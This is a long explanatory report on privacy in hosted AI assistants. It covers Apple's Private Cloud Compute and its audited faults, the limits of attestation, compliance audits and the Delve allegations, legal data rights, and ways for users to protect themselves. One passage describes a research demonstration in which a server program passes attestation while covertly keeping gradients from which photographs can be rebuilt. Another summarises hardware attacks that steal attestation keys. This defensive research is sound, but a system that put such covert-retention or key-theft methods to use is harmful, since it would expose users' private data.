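In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) studied the software on users' devices and tested how Apple's servers responded to altered requests. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs broadly follow the published procedure. They also found that answers did not depend on earlier requests. This fits Apple's promise to delete data but can't prove that the data is deleted, because a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

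The faults they found concerned the tokens. A device first gets a long-lived token showing that it may use PCC, and then uses it to collect one-time tokens for individual requests. Apple signs both kinds without seeing their contents, so it should be unable to connect them with a person. In practice:

- An extra value attached to each one-time token lets anyone who also has the long-lived token work out which requests belong together. Apple reduces this risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that processes the request.
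- The servers accepted the same one-time token between two and five times.
- The servers did not check that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, although Apple's documentation said they did.
- The servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token, although Apple's published source code includes that check.

None of these faults let the researchers read anyone's request. The missing signature check still weakens Apple's argument that people can trust the system because they can inspect it. Someone who had read only the source code would have believed that the servers performed the check.

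Outsiders cannot easily catch such differences because Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which would let anyone compile the source code and confirm that the result exactly matches the published program. Researchers instead have to analyse the finished program without the labels that would help them navigate it. Apple thanked Dittmar and colleagues and clarified its documentation, but did not change the procedure or the checks.

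### Where a Siri request goes in late 2026

Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in March 2026, when PCC ran only on Apple's own servers. In June Apple extended it to Google's data centres. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026) had already given the reported reasons: PCC's servers took longer to update than others, and their chips, designed for consumer devices, were poorly suited to very large models.

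The extension came with Siri AI, a new version of the assistant that can search a user's messages, emails and photos and answer questions about what is on the screen. Apple (2026) announced a beta for later in the year but said Siri AI would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or in China until Apple had met regulators' requirements.

*Apple says its AI is still private*, a June news report, describes how Apple divides the work among its models. Requests that Siri passes to ChatGPT follow different rules, set out in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* (December 2025):

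| Request | Where it runs | What happens to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple task | The user's device | It stays on the device |
| Harder question, or creating an image | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC deletes it after answering |
| Complex reasoning, or a task that uses other tools | PCC on Google's servers | PCC deletes it after answering |
| Request to ChatGPT without signing in | OpenAI | OpenAI may not train on it, or store it unless the law requires |
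| Request to ChatGPT while signed in | OpenAI | The user's ChatGPT settings apply, so OpenAI may store it and train on it |

A request that runs on Google's servers goes to a model Apple built with Gemini technology, not to Google's Gemini assistant. Apple controls the software that runs the model. Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that iPhones ask for permission before sending data to Google's servers.

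A request to ChatGPT leaves PCC. The ChatGPT extension is off by default, and Siri asks before using it unless the user has named ChatGPT or turned off the confirmation. OpenAI is obliged not to store requests from people who have not signed in, but as with zero data retention (ZDR), the phone has no attestation to check, so the user relies on a promise. More vendors may follow. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* reported that a test version of iOS 27 contained code for choosing Claude or Gemini in Siri.

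Other requests fall outside these protections. Questions about current events may go to Apple's web search, which has its own privacy terms. Apple also lets some outside developers use its models on PCC in their apps. Even if PCC deletes its copy of what a user types into such an app, the developer can keep another.

The division of tasks between the device and Apple's servers also changes. In Dittmar and colleagues' tests, proofreading and image creation ran on the device, while summarising text used PCC. By September 2026, Apple's notice listed image creation as a task for PCC. The researchers found that the device selected where to run each task without notifying the user, and they found no setting that kept every task local.

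It is harder to say how well the Google part now works. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests may have had weaker protection. According to InfoQ (2026), neither company had disclosed how much capacity Apple would use or in which regions.

### Similar systems from Google, WhatsApp and Confer

Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik promises that Gemini models in the cloud will have the same privacy assurances as processing on a phone. At launch, outsiders depended mainly on a review by NCC Group, a security consultancy that had examined the system for Google. It concluded that Google had greatly limited the risk of data being exposed, unless the company as a whole decided to expose it.

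WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in April 2025, lets people use AI on their messages, for example to summarise unread ones. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, and sending them to an ordinary AI server would undo that protection. The user's phone checks the server's software against a ledger that a third party keeps. This makes it harder for Meta to show one user a different record from everyone else's than it would be if Meta kept the ledger itself.

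Confer, a much smaller assistant from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, lets outsiders verify more than PCC does. It launched with reproducible builds and a public log of releases, so a programmer can rebuild the server software from its source code and compare the result with what the server attests. Dittmar and colleagues could not do this with PCC. However, fewer people may be willing to check a small company's software than Apple's, which comes with rewards of up to $1 million.

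### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies a program, but a phone cannot tell from a hash whether that program behaves well. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this difference using Apple Reference Image, a feature that uses PCC to help prove that a photograph came from a real camera. PCC has to decrypt the raw photograph to do this.

The researchers built a small imitation of the system with two server programs and listed both in its log. Both programs processed a photograph and returned it, but one also secretly saved information from it. For all 27 test photographs, both programs passed the phone's checks and returned identical files. When the researchers removed the data-saving program from the log, the check rejected it, so the check was working.

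The program did not save the photograph as such. It saved a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust an AI model during training. For one unit in the simple model they used, the gradient of the weights equals the gradient of the bias multiplied by the input:

∇W = ∇b × x, so x = ∇W ÷ ∇b

Here x is the list of brightness values in the picture. If a picture has three dots with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and ∇b is 0.4, the program saves 0.4 together with 0.08, 0.20 and 0.36. Dividing each of the last three numbers by 0.4 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the original picture.

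The saved data took up about 48 kilobytes per photograph and was enough to rebuild a small version, 64 by 64 pixels, almost perfectly. A company could therefore delete every photograph and still keep the equivalent of a copy. Recovering inputs from larger models trained on many pictures at once is not always so easy.

The experiment ran on the researchers' own computers and is not evidence that Apple does this. Real PCC servers would also make it harder. The dishonest program saved its data to a local disk, but a PCC server's disk becomes unreadable at each restart, and only approved kinds of data may leave the machine. To get the data out, Apple would need to build that ability into the software, record the software in the log and publish it where researchers could find it.

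That reply depends on somebody finding it. Husain and Nguyen point out that reviewers would have to examine the AI models and settings as well as the ordinary code, and a model's billions of numbers do not show what it does the way code can. They recommend an explicit ban on learning from users' photographs, no permanent storage or outgoing connections unless auditors approve them, and a full account of what PCC retains.

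### Who reads the log

The phone compares hashes automatically, but most users could not understand the software that the hashes identify. They depend on a few specialists to read it and disclose any problems. Users can export a report of the requests their device has sent to PCC, which shows where the requests went but not whether the software there did what Apple says it does.

Relying on outside researchers to check the software is less of a weakness than it sounds, because everyone's phone accepts the same public releases. A researcher who finds a hidden function that copies user data can warn all users at once, and Apple can't quietly withdraw the evidence. This gives Apple a strong reason not to add such a function. Outside specialists can't make the same check on an ordinary vendor, because its server software is secret.

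The delay in publishing weakens this protection. If Apple used the full 90 days, a bad release could handle requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. They could then prove what had happened, but not get the data back. Dittmar and colleagues' work also shows that finding a fault does not guarantee that it will be fixed.

Apple also controls most of what the user is checking. It makes the phone, runs the log and issues the servers' certificates. If it issued a certificate for a fake server, the phone might accept it. To guard against this, Apple says that several of its teams cross-check the hardware while an outside observer watches, and that auditors review the process. These measures would make it hard to set up a fake server secretly, but they do not let the user's phone detect one.

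PCC therefore protects best against a curious employee, a thief with a stolen password or an engineer who switches on too much logging. It protects less well against a deliberate decision by Apple's leadership, though carrying it out would be riskier and involve more people than copying an ordinary database. NCC Group found a similar weakness in Google's system. The design also limits what a court could obtain from PCC.

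### When the distrusted party owns the machine

In 2025 several research teams defeated the hardware protections that Intel and AMD sell for confidential computing. One attack, TEE.fail, also undermined Nvidia's. The researchers needed physical access to a server, but their equipment was inexpensive. In the most serious cases they obtained the secret keys that sign attestations. Such a key lets someone make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the user's device would then send it readable data.

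Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attackers who can physically tamper with the machine. This limit is reasonable for many customers. A bank that rents servers, for example, mainly fears hackers on the internet and relies on the data centre's locks and guards to prevent physical tampering.

This limit matters more when the customer distrusts the data centre's owner, because the guards work for that owner. The technical guarantee holds only while the owner leaves the hardware alone, so customers still rely partly on a promise. The guarantee is still useful because the owner would have to sabotage machines deliberately to read prompts. Sabotage is harder to pass off as an accident than an open database or a forgotten log, and harder to do to millions of people.

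Apple designed PCC with physical attackers in mind. It photographs server components at high resolution during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again on arrival. The rule against targeting means someone who breaks into one server gets a random share of requests. The 2025 attacks were on other companies' products, but that doesn't prove Apple's chips would resist similar attacks.

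But the servers at Google use Intel processors and Nvidia chips with the kinds of protection that researchers attacked. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it does not rely on those protections alone. It keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so a key stolen from an unlisted machine should be useless. For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation must also rest on hardware from at least two independent makers, so stealing one maker's key should not be enough.

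One of the three makers is Google, whose Titan security chip is in the servers. If a user is worried about Google itself, a signature from Google's chip adds little, and the protection depends on the other maker's hardware, which sits in Google's building. Apple has not said which combinations of makers cover which parts, so it is hard to judge how much this matters. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, wrote for Google that the platform meets the system's strict security requirements, but Google is the company this user is worried about.

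In Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026), a senior Apple executive offers a different reassurance, saying that Apple's devices may communicate only with software that Apple has signed. This prevents Google from simply installing its own software on the servers, but it does not protect against the physical attacks, in which a machine falsely reports that it is running the approved software.

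### Who holds the key to the memory

A server that keeps no data after each request can't use facts from earlier ones, such as a user's penicillin allergy. An assistant with long-term memory has to store those facts somewhere, and whoever holds the key to that store can read them.

Siri AI keeps much of this information on the user's device. The index it searches for old emails, messages and photos runs entirely there, and the device sends PCC only what a request needs. The vendor therefore has no central collection of memory notes to leak, though someone who unlocks the device can still read what is on it.

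The new Siri app copies a user's conversation history between devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage, because people expect to continue on a laptop what they started on a phone. Apple describes this as private in its announcement but does not specify who holds the encryption key. Apple has a key to some kinds of iCloud data and can help a customer who has lost every device recover them, while for other kinds only the user's devices have the key. If Apple held the key to Siri's history, a court could order it to hand over conversations that PCC had erased.

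Confer encrypts chat history with keys that stay with the user, so the company can't read the history or restore it if the user loses the keys.

PCC may also keep some data for a short time after answering a request. ConductAtlas captured a new contents list for Apple's PCC guide, which includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that keeps a limited amount of information between requests while a connection stays open. This is a sensible way to handle a conversation, but the list does not include the limits that determine how long the data is kept.

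### Catching abuse and improving answers without reading chats

Unlike authorised staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, Apple's staff cannot read PCC conversations that may break the rules. Automated filters inside the protected server can still block harmful requests, and Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's filters resembled those of other AI companies. But a filter that sent suspicious text to a human reviewer would break Apple's promise that nobody but the user can see it.

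Apple can also limit how much a device uses the service. In the researchers' tests, one long-lived token worked for about 1,000 requests before Apple blocked it until the next day. Sending 400 requests in a row in one day could lead to a block of one to two months. These limits hinder someone who automates thousands of requests, but a person planning a crime may need only a few.

Anthropic wants to spot misuse that spans many requests, which requires linking them. PCC's designers wanted to prevent such linking. Yet Apple includes the long-lived token with each request so that it can act against abuse in future, and the token helps make the linking fault possible, because a system that can recognise repeat offenders can also recognise ordinary users who return.

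Apple also could not have contractors rate real PCC conversations to improve answers, the way OpenAI does in Project Lily. It can ask users to volunteer data instead. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company stores and reviews additional data from people who opt in to improving Siri. It also collects overall trends from users who agree to share device analytics.

PCC's older model lagged behind its rivals. Dittmar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview outperformed it by 16.7% to 22.8% on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Not training on users' chats may have contributed to the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. Apple has since introduced models built with Gemini technology. The strongest runs under the same rule against keeping users' requests, yet an Apple executive described it as similar in quality to Google's best.

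## What a user can check and demand

An iPhone can check a Private Cloud Compute server before sending it a request. Most hosted assistants offer no such check, so their users depend on other evidence of how the vendor treats conversations, which varies greatly in reliability.

| Kind of evidence | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can see | Settings, memory notes, a downloaded copy of the data | It covers only what the vendor displays or sends |
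| What an auditor attests | SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certificate | The vendor chooses and pays the auditor |
| What a law or contract makes enforceable | Rights to a copy, to deletion and to notice of a breach | The user has to discover the violation first |
| The vendor's word | Staff vetting, deletion of every copy | Outsiders cannot check it |

Users may not see everything a vendor has stored about them. Parents didn't when Amazon kept the transcripts of deleted Alexa recordings. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, found that the memory notes on display and the agents' answers to general questions under-reported what the agents had stored by 20% on average. Some information, including sensitive details, also resurfaced after deletion. Users can't delete notes they can't find, so the audit recommends that vendors disclose everything about a user that can influence the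 agent's later behaviour.

### What a SOC 2 Type II report examines

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on how a company protects the data it handles. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. According to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), a Type I report covers the design of the company's controls, meaning its rules, checks and technical barriers. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results.

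Suppose a vendor requires managers to cancel a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and is suitable. For a Type II report, the auditor also picks some employees who left that year and compares the day each left with the day they lost access.

Security is the only category a SOC 2 audit has to cover. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* lists four optional ones, including privacy, which covers whether the company collects, uses, keeps and deletes personal information appropriately. A vendor can therefore have a genuine SOC 2 report even if the auditor never tested whether it deletes chats on time.

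Auditors also measure a company largely against its own commitments. A vendor that promises to delete chats after five years can pass if it does so, and it can pass while people review those chats if its terms allow it.

### What an ISO 27001 certificate examines

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company pays a certification body to check that the company has a working process for finding risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The certificate is usually a page or two long and names the part of the business it covers, but it does not describe the auditor's tests.

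### What both cover about staff

The SOC 2 criteria include a "point of focus", or guide for the auditor, on whether a company considers the backgrounds of staff, contractors and suppliers' employees when deciding whether to employ and keep them. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls need not address every point of focus, so a favourable report does not prove that the vendor checks everyone's background.

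ISO 27001 is more explicit about staff checks. O'Reilly's *People Controls (ISO/IEC 27001, A.6)* quotes a control that calls for checks on all candidates before they join and "on an ongoing basis", in proportion to the sensitivity of the information they will handle. The checks may cover identity, qualifications and references. However, according to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022*, a company can leave the control out if it justifies doing so in a document called the Statement of Applicability.

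Even if a vendor requires background checks, an auditor usually verifies them for only a sample of employees. If 5% of new employees had skipped the check, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 28% of the time (0.95^25). The sample may also leave out reviewers at an outsourcing firm, because a SOC 2 report can exclude a supplier's controls.

Both standards also cover who can open data. SOC 2 auditors check whether the company grants access by role and removes it when people no longer need it. A customer may learn more from those tests than from the ones on screening, since the Ring employee misused access that his job never required.

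### Whether a consumer can get the reports

A consumer usually can't get a SOC 2 report. Sensiba's *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report* quotes the standard wording, which restricts the report to the company, its business customers and partners, prospective customers, their auditors, and regulators, provided they know enough to understand it. The restriction is sensible because a detailed list of a vendor's defences would also help an attacker.

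The public version is a SOC 3 report, which includes the auditor's opinion but leaves out the tests. Companies may distribute it freely, though they don't have to produce one. A user who finds one on a vendor's website can check the auditor's name, the period, the categories and the products it covers. An audit of a vendor's business service may not cover the free app.

### The allegations against Delve

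All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that helps companies prepare for audits, of supplying compliance reports with no real examination behind them. The writer, who describes working for one of Delve's customers, says Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000 and eventually agreed to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack) included (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

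The customer could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any work. According to DeepDelver, more than half of the listed measures did not exist. Delve's platform also offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions and audit firms signed them without independent review.

Part of the evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to clients' reports. Development Corporate, a business blog, relays the finding that 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports had identical standard text, including grammatical errors.

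Delve denied the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve does not issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It described the ready-made documents as templates for customers to edit, and said that similar wording was normal because the reports follow common standards. According to TechInformed, Delve replied on 20 March and offered customers free re-audits four days later.

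Delve conceded more in a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Kaushik, its chief executive, apologised to customers and admitted that the company "fell short" as it grew. Kaushik said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and had stopped all automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, stolen data and used it in a smear campaign.

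Shared wording is weak evidence of fraud, because companies using the same template would describe many of their controls in similar words. Conclusions written before an auditor had tested anything would be much stronger evidence. Delve says its customers receive a draft report before the auditors test the controls, but it does not say whether the draft contained test results. The alleged theft, if it happened, would explain how the documents became public, but it would not show that they were false.

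The accusations have not been proven in court. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup programme that backed it.

The accounting profession was also concerned about fast audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May 2026 AICPA warned about firms whose SOC 2 work for different clients had identical reports, sample sizes and tests, which does not meet professional standards. Reviewers who suspect this will often compare about five of a firm's audits. But firms are peer reviewed only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a careless firm could issue many reports between reviews.

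The dispute also affected the AI supply chain. TechInformed discusses it alongside a malware incident at LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to different AI models. LiteLLM had advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certifications. Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would recertify with another compliance firm and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced the new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. A customer who looked only at the badge on LiteLLM's website could not have told the two reports apart.

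### Legal rights and their deadlines

Users have some legal rights that do not depend on an auditor. The GDPR protects people in the EU. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) protects residents of that state, but only against businesses above certain thresholds, so it may not cover a small app developer. A separate California law covers notice of breaches.

| Right | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
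| A copy of one's data | Within one month, or three for complex requests | Within 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
| Deletion | Same deadlines, with exceptions | Same deadlines, with exceptions |
| Knowing who received the data | Usually the actual recipients, on request | Categories of recipients |
| Notice of a breach to users | "Without undue delay", if the risk to them is high | Within 30 days, for listed kinds of data |
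| Notice of a breach to the authorities | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 15 days of telling users, if more than 500 residents are affected |

California's 30-day limit for telling users about a breach took effect in January 2026, but a company can take longer if police need it to or while it works out what happened. The data listed in the law includes medical information and bank details combined with a name, but not every secret that people tell a chatbot. The theft of a conversation about an affair might not require notice in California, though it could count as a high risk to the user in the EU. In both places, the deadline helps users only after the company has found the breach. The three providers in the Dragos experiment did not know about theirs for up to four months.

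Neither law makes it easy to recover data from a trained model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that vendors can hardly answer a person's request for access to their data in such a model. They could prompt the model for information about the person, but the output might be false, and no set of prompts would extract everything.

### How companies answer requests

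OpenAI publishes its own figures for 2024, covering users worldwide, in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026):

| Request | Received | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 1,633,986 | 534 | 0.03% |
| Deletion | 751,976 | 12,728 | 1.7% |
| Correction | 76,626 | 1,066 | 1.4% |

OpenAI's average response took less than 72 hours, far quicker than either law requires. One reason it denies requests is that it could not verify the account. The figures show how quickly OpenAI responds but not how fully, because it counts requests fulfilled "in whole or in part" as completed.

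Incomplete answers to access requests are common elsewhere. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed 121 requests connected with the group's cases since 2018. Of these, 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. Most of the companies were not AI vendors, and the figures probably exaggerate the general failure rate because noyb's cases tend to involve companies it suspects of breaking the law. Still, *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined major online services without starting from legal complaints and found that none met all the requirements.

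Smaller AI products can make it harder for users to delete their data or learn their rights. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined 25 mental health apps and found that 15 accepted deletion requests only by email. To erase their old records, users of these apps have to send an email that creates a new record of having used a therapy app. One app, CBT Guide, mentioned no way to delete data. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that the companion apps Linky and Nomi omitted required information about users' GDPR rights and claimed they could use data for "any purpose".

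The right of access in Europe may also become narrower. As part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission has proposed limiting it to "data protection purposes". Under that limit, a vendor might be able to refuse if the woman with the tablets asked for her old chats as evidence for her hearing. According to noyb, the proposal was still under discussion in April 2026.

### Checking ChatGPT from start to finish

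Suppose the woman lives in the EU and has a personal ChatGPT account. She could check it in this order:

1. **Training.** Under "Data controls" in the settings, she turns off the option to improve the model.
2. **Memory.** Under "Personalization", she reads the saved notes, deletes those she doesn't want and decides whether to leave memory on. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a note taken from it.
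3. **Retention.** She finds no setting that erases ordinary chats automatically, so she deletes old ones herself.
4. **Suppliers.** OpenAI publishes a list of the companies that process data for its business customers. For personal accounts, its documents mainly describe kinds of recipients, such as service providers.
5. **Human review.** She finds OpenAI's four reasons for letting people read chats on its help page.
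6. **Breach contact.** The GDPR requires a privacy policy to include contact details for the company's data protection officer, if it has one. She notes those details, along with dsar@openai.com, OpenAI's address for privacy requests.

She can then request her data through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. The standard download is the quickest way to get her chats, but an email lets her ask for things that it may leave out:

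- her chats, files, memory notes and any scores from abuse filters
- the name of each company that received her conversations
- the date and purpose of each occasion when staff opened them
- any information about her that came from advertisers
- how long OpenAI will keep each kind of data.

The request for company names is based on a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against the Austrian postal service. The court held that people who ask are entitled to the identity of the actual recipients of their data, unless the company cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. An answer such as "service providers" would therefore not normally be enough.

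A second 2023 ruling supports asking about staff access. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who also worked there, wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The court decided that he could learn when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were. European users can use the ruling to ask an AI vendor about access logs, although no published case shows how a vendor has answered.

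The question about advertisers follows from a change to OpenAI's policy. ConductAtlas recorded in June 2026 that OpenAI had revised the policy to disclose that it receives information about Free and Go users from advertisers and other data partners.

Dash and colleagues report that their volunteers' downloads included conversations, a list of shared chats and the answers the user had rated. The researchers do not mention a record of staff access. About a third of the 80 volunteers were in the United States, so OpenAI evidently gives copies to people outside Europe too.

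The download can also show which message led to a memory note. Dash and colleagues searched the files for the phrase "model set context updated", which marked each change to memory, and traced each change back to the user's message. They found such changes for 65 of the 80 participants. The woman could use the same search to compare her download with the notes on her screen, though OpenAI may have changed the file format since.

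### What the documents leave open

The check gives her clear answers about settings and much less about people:

| Question | What she can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI train on new chats? | Not if she opts out and gives no feedback | Which existing models learned from old ones |
| When does a deleted chat disappear? | Normally within 30 days | Whether an exception covers her chat |
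| Can people read her chats? | Yes, for the four reasons given | How many people, and how often |
| Does OpenAI record their access? | It says it logs all of it | Who reviews the log, and what they have found |
| Does it vet the readers? | No details in the pages on human access and privacy requests | Which checks it makes, and whether they cover contractors |

An access request is unlikely to reveal how a company vets its contractors, because its hiring rules are not the user's personal data. A user can write to OpenAI and ask whether it checks contractors' backgrounds, repeats the checks, and requires outsourcing firms to do the same. OpenAI has no duty to answer, and the user could not verify its reply.

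OpenAI is not unusual in this. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* summarises a study comparing how the vendors of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek reuse chats and let people read them. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the study found more "structural opacity" than abuse.

### Sending less

A user can control what they type without relying on anyone's promise. The American women interviewed in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, protected themselves mainly in this way. They rarely used the privacy settings, and some thought that typing "Delete" into the chat would erase their data.

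**Temporary chats** suit questions the user won't need to return to, though the vendor still receives the text and may keep it for a short time. ABC News quotes similar advice from the Stanford researcher Jennifer King, who also recommends removing all personal information from medical files before uploading them. A black box drawn over a name in a PDF may leave the text underneath, so copying the necessary passages into a new document is safer.

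**Removing details** works best when the answer does not depend on them. The woman could ask, "Can a new blood pressure tablet cause dizziness, and is it safe to drive?" The assistant needs the name of the drug, but not the hearing, the court or the day. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions this way. More than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented the model from linking sensitive information to the user and kept roughly the same meaning. Software judged whether the meaning was kept, so users might have been less satisfied with the answers than this result suggests.

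Some requests only work if the user includes the details. An assistant can't improve a letter to an employer about a dispute unless the user describes the dispute. Replacing the names with "my manager" and "the company" still removes the easiest way to search for the people involved, though an unusual story may identify them anyway.

**Separate accounts** keep subjects apart. If the woman used one account for health and another, linked to her calendar, for daily planning, her medical notes would not appear in the planning assistant's memory. A malicious link opened in the planning account also could not be used to search her health chats. A separate email address for each account makes it harder for a tracker to match them, but the vendor may still be able to connect them through a phone number, payment card or internet address.

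**Using the vendor's service directly** keeps an app developer, routing service or reseller from holding a copy of the data, but the vendor's own suppliers may still have access to it.

Some governments decide for their employees what data they may give AI tools. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* describes guidelines from Taiwan's cabinet that bar its staff from giving generative AI confidential or personal information, and a July 2026 guide that tells Hong Kong officials to keep classified and personal data out of public AI platforms.

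### Planting a canary link

A user can try a small version of the Dragos experiment. Free services such as Canarytokens create a unique web link and email the user when someone opens it. The user pastes the link into one conversation, keeps no other copy that a person or program might find, and records the date.

An alert within seconds probably means that the assistant opened the link to answer the question. If an alert arrives three weeks later, some system must have stored the link, but the visit could still have come from a security scanner. The user can give the vendor the time and IP address of a late visit and ask for an explanation.

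An unopened link proves very little, because someone could read the whole conversation without opening it, and one link tests only one chat. The link should lead only to the canary service, not to a real document.

### Running a model on one's own computer

Running a model locally keeps the conversation off other people's servers. The free programs Ollama and llama.cpp can run openly published models on an ordinary computer. Ollama also has a cloud mode that runs models on remote servers, so the user has to choose a model that runs locally.

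The main limit is memory. An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, and a compressed version often uses four bits, or half a byte, for each:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters ÷ 2

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, plus some for the conversation, and fits on many laptops. One with 70 billion needs about 35 gigabytes, which requires an expensive computer. The largest open models have around a trillion parameters and need about 500 gigabytes.

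The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for self-hosting is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. A $20-a-month subscription to a hosted assistant would take 29 years to cost as much. The machine has 128 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the 70-billion-parameter model but not the largest ones. For most teams, Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile only for their most sensitive work.

A model small enough to run on a laptop can shorten a letter, correct its grammar or sort notes reasonably well. It knows fewer facts than the best hosted models, makes more mistakes on difficult questions, and cannot search the web unless the user adds that feature, which means queries leave the laptop again. A wrong answer to the question about tablets and driving could do more harm than a leak. The woman could ask a pharmacist, or use the local model to remove names from her letters and send the rest to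 a stronger assistant.

Local use also makes the owner responsible for security. Malicious software on the laptop, or anyone who can unlock it, could read the saved chats.

### Which measures help against which route

| Measure | Outside attackers | Suppliers and trackers | Insiders | The vendor's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out details | Less to steal | Less to receive | Less to read | Less to reuse |
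| Deleting old chats | Helps after erasure | Does not recall copies | Helps after erasure | Does not undo training |
| Using temporary chats | Shortens the risk | Little effect | Safety review can continue | Prevents training |
| Opting out of training | Little effect | Little effect | Stops most reading to improve models | Stops most training on new chats |
| Unlinking mail and calendars | Limits prompt injection | Fewer details in prompts | Fewer details in chats | Less new data to keep |
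| Using separate accounts | One stolen login opens less | Harder to match subjects | Harder to match subjects | Harder to build one profile |
| Going directly to the vendor | Fewer databases to attack | Avoids routers and resellers | Fewer companies' staff | No effect |
| Planting a canary link | May reveal a theft | May reveal stored prompts | May reveal a reader | No effect |
| Running a local model | No vendor database to attack | No supplier receives the chat | No vendor staff can read it | The vendor has no copy |

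Blocking trackers in the browser adds some protection against the second route. None of these measures recalls text that has already left the vendor.

### What only businesses and regulators can obtain

A business customer can read the full SOC 2 report, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement, and look for the tests of staff screening and access. It can send the vendor a questionnaire about background checks and write the answers into the contract. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data on a customer's behalf needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another supplier. Large customers may negotiate zero data retention or the right to audit the vendor themselves. Someone who uses an assistant at work can ask their employer what the vendor promised about the people who read chats.

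A regulator can go further than a user and demand a vendor's internal records, as the FTC did with Amazon. Anyone in the EU can complain for free to their national data protection authority if a vendor ignores an access request or answers only part of it. Californians can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general. A useful complaint includes the original request, its date, the vendor's reply and the question left unanswered, such as when and why staff opened the user's chats.
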